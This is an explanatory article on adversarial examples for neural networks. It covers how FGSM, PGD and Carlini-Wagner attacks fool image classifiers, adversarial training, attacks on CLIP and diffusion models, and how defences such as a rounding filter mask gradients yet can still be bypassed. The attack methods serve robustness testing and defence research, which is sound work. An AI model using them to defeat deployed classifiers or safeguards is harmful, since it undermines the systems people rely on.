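# Adversarial examples as a test of neural networks: from projected gradient descent to image generators and multimodal models

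## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network fail, usually without a person noticing the change. In the standard case, a network correctly names the object in a photograph. An attacker then moves each of the photograph's colour values up or down by a few steps, and the same network names something else, often with high confidence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that networks get adversarial examples wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise changes the image much more.

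So the attacker has to search for the change. Much of the research is about how to search and what we can conclude when a search succeeds or fails. Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers, then applied them to image generators, AI photo editors and models that take pictures and text together.

### The definition

Write the model as a function C that takes an input x and returns a label C(x), and write y for the correct label. For a colour image, x is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), on a scale from 0 to 1 or, in a stored file, in whole steps from 0 to 255. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size, written ‖δ‖, that the perturbation may have. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

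C(x) = y,  C(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and every value of x + δ still lies within the scale, so that the result is a valid picture.

Requiring C(x) = y excludes images the network already misclassifies. The limit on δ stands in for the requirement that the correct label is still y, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a washing machine with a picture of a dog, and the network would be right to change its answer. If the change is small enough, the picture still shows a washing machine.

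Usage varies a little. Kurakin and colleagues call every image an attack produces "adversarial", even if the network classifies it correctly, so the word on a chart does not always mean the attack worked.

### Measuring the change

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual measures of how much an image has been changed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ.

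An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 250, red can end anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255, since 255 is the maximum. An attacker who wants as much red and blue and as little green as possible changes (120, 64, 250) to (128, 56, 255). On the scale from 0 to 1, red rises from 0.471 to 0.502.

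The ℓ∞ size of this change is 8/255, or about 0.031, and it stays the same if the attacker changes every other pixel by the same amount. The ℓ2 size grows with the number of pixels changed, from about 0.05 for one pixel to about 12 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in which all 150,528 values move by 8 steps. Turning a single black pixel white has an ℓ2 size of 1.7, a seventh of that of the faint change to the whole picture, but an ℓ∞ size of 1, about thirty times as large. A network can therefore resist one kind of small change and fail on the other, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies a norm and a budget.

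Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue for ℓ∞ based on how computers store images. An 8-bit file discards every difference below 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react when each value changes by less than that. This is a good argument, but it covers only changes smaller than one step of 1/255, and a budget of 8/255 is eight steps. Larger budgets rest on a claim about human eyesight. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 steps for most of their experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) likewise treats budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps as usually imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner grant that no norm matches human perception and leave a better measure to future work. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness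 of Neural Networks”* (2022), Carlini judges that the field had still not made much progress on finding one.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier gives each label a probability. The loss L measures how badly the classifier does on one input. It is commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

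To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This is a list of numbers, one for each colour value, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one pass. The attacker then knows, for each of the 150,528 values, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, at least for a very small step.

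An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong label t chosen in advance. The difference matters most when there are many labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, which produces errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. Some targets are easier to reach than others, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

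### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. Many deployed models are closed, meaning that outsiders can send inputs and read the answers but can't see the weights. An attacker can query a closed model repeatedly and use the answers to work out which alterations help. The attacker can also use transfer, which means computing the adversarial example on a surrogate (an open model whose weights the attacker has) and trying it on the closed model.

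An attacker can combine queries and transfer by putting a few samples to the target, recording its labels, training a surrogate on them and attacking the surrogate. Carlini and Wagner give this possibility as their reason for assuming that the attacker has full access to the model, since keeping the weights secret protects a model less than its owner might hope. In a small demonstration that supports this, Kurakin and colleagues printed an altered photograph of a washer and held a phone with an image-recognition app up to it. The app misclassified it, although they had made the image without access to the app's model.

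An attack's threat model specifies what the attacker knows, which changes are allowed and how large they can be. Results under different threat models are not directly comparable.

### From spam filters to gradient attacks

People were fooling classifiers well before neural networks became dominant in image recognition. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and others got emails past linear spam filters by making a limited number of well-chosen changes. Carlini concedes that his paper with Wagner reads as if the field began in 2014, and that he had not read the earlier work.

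*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, introduced the use of gradients in these attacks. Its main experiment concerns malware in PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. The attack followed the gradient to lower the classifier's score, and whenever the altered file exceeded the distance limit, the attack moved it back to that limit. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by using a surrogate trained on only 100 samples.

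Neural networks appeared to be much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues traced much of this apparent robustness to a weakness in their attack. Over large regions a network's score was almost flat, so the gradient gave no direction to follow and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the file towards the features of legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often.

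Nothing in the PDF work required the change to be invisible. That came with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also gave adversarial examples their name; a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), credits them with the first attack on deep image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, by minimising

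c · ‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t)

over all δ that leave a valid picture, and by repeating the search with different values of the constant c. A large c keeps the change small; a small c puts more weight on reaching the label. Goodfellow and colleagues sum up what came out of it. On ImageNet the eye could not tell the altered pictures from the originals, and the same altered picture often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

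The search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

θ is the weights and x′ is the altered image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves by the full ε, even if it hardly affects the loss. This is the right choice under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each value separately. The change from (120, 64, 250) to (128, 56, 255) above is such a step, where the gradient signs are plus, minus, plus and the third value is clipped at 255.

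If the loss rose in a straight line, one step would be the worst possible change. One step is also the worst change for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On MNIST, the full set of handwritten digits, a small neural network of a type called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget there was 0.25, or about 64 steps out of 255, which is a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits easily. That is a fair defense for digits, but a budget of that size would be hard to justify for photographs.

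A real network's loss curves, and one long step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues took many short ones:

x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′ₙ, y)))

They start from the original image, compute a new gradient at each step, and clip every value to the range the budget allows. With α set to one colour step and a budget of 8, their rule gives ten rounds. The red value can rise from 120 to 128 in eight rounds, and clipping then stops it from going higher. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value moves back down, which the one-step method cannot do. They ran the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a strong classifier of the time. The one-step method halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets but reduced it little further until the budget passed 32 colour steps. The iterated method lowered accuracy more at any budget below 48, and the version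 aimed at the least likely label made the network misclassify most images at quite small budgets.

Carlini and Wagner went back to the search for the smallest change and asked what function to minimise. They tried seven. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, came out worst, with changes roughly three times as large as the best function needed. Their attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

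and Z stands for the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. The inner difference is the lead of the best rival label over the target. It drops to zero when the target catches up, and κ sets how far ahead the target must then get. With this they broke defensive distillation, a way of training networks that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded every time. On ImageNet they could, in an extreme case, make Inception v3 fail by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

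Carlini later said that the attack was too complicated, with 10,000 gradient steps inside twenty rounds of tuning, and that plain gradient descent works almost as well. The plain version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed set after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard. Like the fast gradient sign method, PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss within it, whereas Szegedy's and Carlini and Wagner's attacks look for the smallest change that works. With a fixed budget, networks can be compared by a single number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

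### A threat and a test

Mądry and colleagues begin with two reasons to study adversarial examples. The first is security, since classifiers are increasingly used in cars, face recognition and malware detection, where someone may want them to fail. The second is that a network has not learned the underlying concepts robustly if its answer changes when nothing visible has changed. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the second point more harshly, comparing such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail on other inputs.

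The two purposes call for different experiments, and papers often switch between them. Experiments about real attackers should match what those attackers can do, and attackers seldom need to make their changes invisible. A spammer, for example, can rewrite the whole email. Carlini observes that in many security settings a large change, or an entirely new input, works just as well, and says that researchers study small perturbations because they are the harder case. Attackers do face other constraints. An altered PDF must still carry a working exploit, and an altered picture may have to work when captured by a camera.

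The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial images still fool a network when seen through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the network. In the similar set-up of *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printing destroyed the perturbations of both the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and the network classified the photographs correctly. Attacks worked there only when they computed their loss from the network's output on the photographed print, and they then often reduced accuracy to zero. An attack's success on a digital file is therefore weak evidence that it will work through a camera, but the failure of the simplest attack does little to show that the network is safe.

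Most of these worries don't apply when the purpose is to test a model. The tester has the weights, so white-box access is realistic. A small perturbation budget is essential, because it guarantees that the correct answer hasn't changed and that the error is the network's. Tiny, invisible perturbations are therefore much easier to justify for testing than for security.

### Two models without a fixed list of labels

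The definition so far assumes a classifier with fixed labels. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has none and instead places images and captions in one vector space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. They used 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, they adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of a true pair point in nearly the same direction, while those of the roughly one billion mismatched pairings point apart. To classify a picture, one encodes the names of the candidate classes and picks the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier, without using any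 of the 1.28 million examples on which ResNet-50 was trained. An attacker can replace the classifier's loss with the closeness between a picture and a caption, whose gradient with respect to the pixels shows how to push the picture towards any caption. Surrogates are easy to obtain, since OpenAI released the weights and others have built replicas such as OpenCLIP. The replicas are not fully independent of the original. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI's CLIP filtered the two billion pairs of LAION-2B, a data set used to train OpenCLIP, and that this connection may help attacks to transfer.

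Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, designed the latent diffusion model to generate pictures with less computation by working on a compressed version of the image. An image encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns such a code back into a picture. With a reduction factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. In training, the designers add random noise to latent codes, and a third network learns to predict the noise, with the squared error of its prediction as the loss. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors, which enter this denoising network through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each region of the image use the words relevant to it. *CoCoNO* (2024) shows attention maps for a prompt with a cow and a buffalo, in which the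 attention for each animal's word is concentrated where that animal stands. To generate a picture, the model starts from a latent code of pure noise, removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, guided by the prompt, and then decodes the result. It uses the image encoder only when it starts from an existing picture, as in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing region. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes the same encoder, denoiser and decoder for medical scans. In such cases, a change to the pixels of the original picture reaches the denoising network only through the latent code.

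## How does projected gradient descent find the most damaging small change?

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ without regard to the loss on images that differ slightly from the training images. Mądry and colleagues build those nearby images into the objective:

min over θ of ρ(θ),  where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. S is the set of allowed perturbations, which in their main experiments is every δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on one image while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average of those highest losses. The statistician Abraham Wald studied min-max problems like this one in the 1930s and 1940s.

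If the cross-entropy on an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct label more than half of the probability and classifies the image correctly. So an inner maximum below 0.69 guarantees that no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks. An attack climbs one of them. If it stops at a loss of 0.3, the maximum is at least 0.3 and may be much higher. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

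### The algorithm

PGD starts from a random point in the allowed set and repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget the set is a box and projecting just means clipping, so apart from the random start this is the iterated method of Kurakin and colleagues. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the usual aim is to lower a function; PGD descends on minus the loss.

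Signed steps help on images that the network classifies with great confidence, where the loss is nearly flat and a step proportional to the gradient would hardly change the image. Mądry and colleagues give a simpler reason: signed steps make the step size easier to choose. The step and the budget are in the same units, so one can work out how far the search can move each colour value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Each colour value can therefore move by up to 14 within a range 16 wide, almost from one end to the other.

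A restart runs the search again from a new random point. The tester keeps the worst result for each image, so an image counts as robust only if no run makes the network misclassify it. Current settings are modest. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluates robustness with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts.

### A picture with two values

Take a "picture" that consists of two values, a and b. Both start at 0, each may move anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is

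L = 2a − b + 4ab

with gradient (2 + 4b, −1 + 4a). At the start the gradient is (2, −1), so its signs are plus and minus. The fast gradient sign method takes one full step in that direction and lands on (1, −1), where L = −1. The loss was 0 before the attack, so the attack has made the picture easier to classify. The cause is the term 4ab. Once a is positive, raising b pays off, but the gradient at (0, 0) contains no trace of this.

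Steps of 0.3 give the search a chance to correct itself:

| Step | a | b | L | Signs of the gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +, − |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.54 | +, + |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | +, + |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.58 | +, + |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.8 | +, + |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.7 | +, + |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | +, + |

After the first step, the sign of the gradient for b flips, so b starts moving in the opposite direction. At steps 4 and 6, the projection reduces a value from 1.2 to 1. The search ends at (1, 1), where L = 5, the highest loss in the square.

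A search that starts at (−0.6, −0.8) fails to find the worst loss. Both gradient entries are negative there, so both values fall, and after two steps the search reaches (−1, −1), where L = 3. The gradient at that corner points out of the square in both coordinates, so the projection returns every later step to the corner. Only a different start would help. With very small steps, every start with a + b below −1/4 ends in this corner, and these starts make up about 38% of the square. A tester who runs the search once from a random point therefore has about a 38% chance of reporting 3 as the worst loss. With five independent random starts, that chance falls below 1%, because all five would have to end in the corner.

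### A hundred thousand starts

A real image has thousands of values instead of two, and PGD could get stuck at many corners of the box where the loss is below its maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points in the box around each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained against PGD.

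The end points were spread across the box. Two of them were typically about as far apart as two random points, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, so they were separate peaks. But the peaks for each image were nearly the same height, with the final losses tightly grouped and no outliers. These losses were much lower on the networks trained against PGD. Some successful perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image, as happened on a smaller scale to b in the table.

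From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, will find much higher losses than PGD does. They call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and compare the idea with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack under the same budget, including future ones.

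The experiment supports this for typical peaks, though ten images are a small sample. If a higher peak drew in more than about 0.003% of the starts, 100,000 runs would have found it with at least 95% probability. The runs could have missed a rarer one. Mądry and colleagues grant that isolated maxima with much larger losses may exist, but argue that gradient methods would have trouble finding them too. The conjecture doesn't cover attackers who don't rely on gradients or who may change the image in ways the box doesn't allow.

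Another objection is that maximising the loss may be the wrong goal. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an image can have a high cross-entropy and still be classified correctly. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At the first, the correct label has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the network is right even though the loss is 2.2. At the second, the correct label has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, so the network is wrong even though the loss is only 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first point and misses the adversarial example at the second.

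To fix this, they maximise the margin, which is a wrong label's raw score minus the correct label's. They run one search for each wrong label and keep the result with the largest margin. A positive margin means the network gives a wrong answer, so if the true maximum of every margin is zero or less, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. The method takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. They report that this simple attack matches AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, on leading robust CIFAR-10 networks.

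It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is also a margin, and the attack was slightly weaker than with cross-entropy. With 40 steps each, their MNIST network kept 94.0% accuracy under the margin loss and 93.2% under cross-entropy. That version does not search for each label in turn, so it does not fully test the proposal.

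### Training on the attack

Adversarial training performs the outer minimization. For each batch of training images, PGD computes adversarial examples against the current weights. The trainer then updates the weights as usual, using the adversarial examples instead of the originals but keeping the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues use one random start per image during training, because each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

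It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss. When the weights change, the most damaging perturbation changes with them, yet the update treats it as fixed. The justification comes from Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. If the loss is smooth and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇_θ ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

We can find the worst perturbation, δ*, first and then hold it constant while differentiating the loss with respect to the weights. This works because, near the current weights, the worst-case loss and the loss at δ* rise and fall together.

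Real networks break these conditions. Common components such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, put kinks in the loss, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. PGD also finds a local peak instead of the true maximum. They argue that the theorem still applies to the part of the box where that peak is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against the example that PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls adversarial training a heuristic that works well in practice but to which the theorem does not strictly apply.

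The most troublesome condition is that there be a single worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary without it. They claimed that if several perturbations tie for the worst, moving the weights against the loss gradient at any one of them would lower the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient and concluded that it must fall when they move the opposite way, but a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions.

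Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give an example in which training on a worst-case change increases the worst-case loss. Let the model have one weight w, let the change δ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be wδ. The worst-case loss is then |w|. At w = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0, so δ = 1 is as bad as any other. The gradient with respect to w at δ = 1 is 1, so training lowers w below 0, which increases |w|.

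This case is harmless because w = 0 was already the best weight. With two weights, the same thing can happen when the weights could still be improved. Suppose two equally damaging perturbations have weight gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against the first gradient lowers the loss on the first perturbation but raises it on the second, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly explains the flaw by noting that a step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others of the same input.

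The experiment with 100,000 starts strengthens this worry, because it produced many distinct perturbations with almost equal losses. Latorre and colleagues propose computing several adversarial examples for each input and combining their gradients into one direction that works against all of them. In the example with two weights, this means lowering the second weight. On CIFAR-10, the method gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales values inside the network, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The support for adversarial training is therefore mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training on both data sets.

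### Large networks and weak attacks

A network also needs enough capacity to achieve low loss under attack. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the points, but a robust one has to keep its decision boundary out of the whole box around each point, which generally makes the boundary more complicated.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. The small versions learned to classify digits when trained on ordinary images, but when trained against PGD at ε = 0.3, they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, their loss on adversarial examples fell. On CIFAR-10, making a residual network ten times as wide raised accuracy under 20 PGD steps only from 43.7% to 45.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 79.4% to 87.3%.

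The attack used in training mattered far more than the width. The accuracies below are for the wide network, trained in three ways and attacked with ε = 8/255:

| Trained on | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

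The middle network looks almost perfectly robust when tested only with the one-step attack, but PGD fools it on every image. The network even does better on images altered by the one-step attack than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explain this by "label leaking". The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbations, and these vary so little that a network can learn to recognise them and use them to help identify the label. The problem is milder at small budgets because the loss is nearly linear, so one step lands near the point that PGD would find.

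One-step training remains attractive because it needs less computation. A seven-step attack needs seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual, compared with twice as much for a one-step attack. Researchers have since tried to fix the failure of one-step training, now called catastrophic overfitting, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) surveys their methods. Some researchers attribute the failure to the fixed step size and adjust the step to how the loss varies. Others store the perturbations from one pass through the data and use them in the next to give the single step a good starting point.

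### How the trained networks held up

Before adversarial training, a network of the same design as the main MNIST model classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, and the one-step attack at ε = 0.3 cut this to 6.4%. After training against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01, it scored 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under the one-step attack. What it scored under PGD depended on how hard the attackers tried:

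| Random starts | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 90.4% | 89.3% |

The attack at the bottom right of this table does 50 times as much work as the one at the top left, with the same network, images and perturbation budget. On a test set of 10,000 digits, it fools the network on about 390 more. A stronger attack could lower robust accuracy below 89.3%. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore include the number of steps and restarts as well as the norm and the budget, and two networks can be compared only if the attacks on them were equally thorough.

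The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, but accuracy drops further. The PGD-trained network classifies 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after 20. Other settings of the 20-step attack did not reduce accuracy much further. Mądry and colleagues call the result significant "but still far from satisfactory". PGD training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs; the same network trained normally gets 95.2% of them right.

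They also tried transfer attacks, which compute the adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the target. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, seven-step PGD left 64.2% accuracy when computed on a PGD-trained copy and 86.0% when computed on an ordinarily trained one, so an attacker without the weights does much worse. Between two ordinarily trained wide networks, transferred PGD examples left 0.0% accuracy, which is oddly lower than the 4.1% left by the same seven steps computed on such a network itself. The transferred examples obey the same budget, so if both figures are for the same network, the search that followed its own gradients missed some adversarial examples.

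The networks were also robust only to changes up to about the size used in training. Accuracy was equal or better at smaller values of ε, and on MNIST it fell sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. Some limit is unavoidable, since an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a plain grey square.

The MNIST network is small enough that people can see from its weights how it resists attacks. It uses only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three only multiplies a pixel by a constant, subtracts a threshold and replaces negative results with zero. If a pixel is so dark that it stays under the threshold even when increased by ε, no allowed change to it has any effect. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

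Mądry and colleagues report that the MNIST network also kept good accuracy against PGD under an ℓ2 budget as large as 4.5, though it had trained only against ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels by enough to cross the filters' threshold. But the filters' gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gives PGD no indication that a larger change would matter. PGD's failure under the ℓ2 budget is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than its failure under the ℓ∞ budget, which is too small to move the darkest pixels past the threshold.

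### Changes to the search since then

PGD remains a usual first test. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, for instance, used it on two open models that answer questions about pictures. Most of the recent work on the algorithm itself concerns the fixed signed step. If g is one entry of the gradient, then

α · sign(g) = (α / |g|) · g

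so a signed step is an ordinary gradient step whose step size is α/|g|. Near a peak g goes to zero and this step size grows without limit, when it ought to shrink. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that such steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind in optimisation, and replaces the sign with a scaling that adapts to the gradients. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and proposes a step size for each value that can only decrease.

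For example, suppose that one colour value would do the most damage at 0.5 and that the search starts at 0 with steps of 0.3. It moves to 0.3, overshoots to 0.6, returns to 0.3, and then alternates between those two positions for ever. Each step depends only on the current position, so once the search returns to a perturbation it has already visited, it can't find anything new.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used this defect to shorten the search. Their version keeps a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs. It also stops when the network makes a mistake, a check they found missing from three widely used software libraries. They tested it on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained for robustness, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image.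 The robust accuracies were identical to those of the full search, and the number of steps fell by up to 96%. For two networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes, the number of steps fell by less than 2%, because most searches on their robust images had not begun to cycle within the limit.

When PGD succeeded, it usually did so within three steps, even on these robust networks, and nearly all the remaining computation went into images on which it never succeeded. But PGD succeeds on some images only after hundreds or thousands of steps, so a tester can't stop early on all of them. A tester can safely stop once PGD enters a cycle, and use the saved steps for new random starts. In the tests on seven CIFAR networks, though, jumping to a new start after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point, much less than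 the 20 restarts had on MNIST.

Doldo and colleagues also compared fixed steps with Auto-PGD, a variant that adapts its step size and uses momentum, partly to avoid cycles. With a limit of 500 steps, fixed steps gave lower robust accuracy on five of the seven CIFAR networks, and on three the gap was more than ten points. They ran Auto-PGD with its library's default settings, which may partly explain gaps that wide. Robust accuracy under plain PGD with 1,000 steps was within one point of RobustBench's figures, which come from several attacks combined, on all but one of the ImageNet networks, and within three points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the difference was as large as seven points.

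## How can a robust network be told from a failed attack?

An adversarial example is easy to verify by measuring the change and running the altered image through the network. If an attack finds no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, either none exists or the search missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

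The people who design a defence usually also test it, and a weak attack makes their result look better. A reported robust accuracy of 80% may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a robust network.

### How a defence can spoil the gradient

If following the gradient doesn't lead to a higher loss, PGD fails whether or not adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. A network can learn it during training, as one did when Mądry and colleagues trained it on one-step examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design makes masking unavoidable, and distinguish three kinds.

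Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation without a usable derivative or because its arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run, so a gradient computed on one run can be misleading on the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor for every round. Over 200 rounds, halving the gradient each time makes it too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores a zero, while doubling it each time makes it overflow.

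### A filter that rounds colour values

Suppose a defender tries to remove small perturbations with a filter that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before it reaches the network. The filter turns 108, 109 and 110 all into 96, so its derivative at 109 is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel with value 109 is the network's derivative at 96 multiplied by the filter's derivative at 109, so it is also zero. The same is true for every value except those exactly on the boundary between two levels. PGD therefore gets a gradient of all zeros and never leaves its starting point.

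Adversarial examples still exist with the filter in place. With a budget of 8, an attacker can raise a colour value from 109 to 113, which changes the filter's output from 96 to 128, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 32. About half of all possible colour values are close enough to a rounding boundary for this budget to push them across. The attacker only lacks a gradient to work out which way to change each value.

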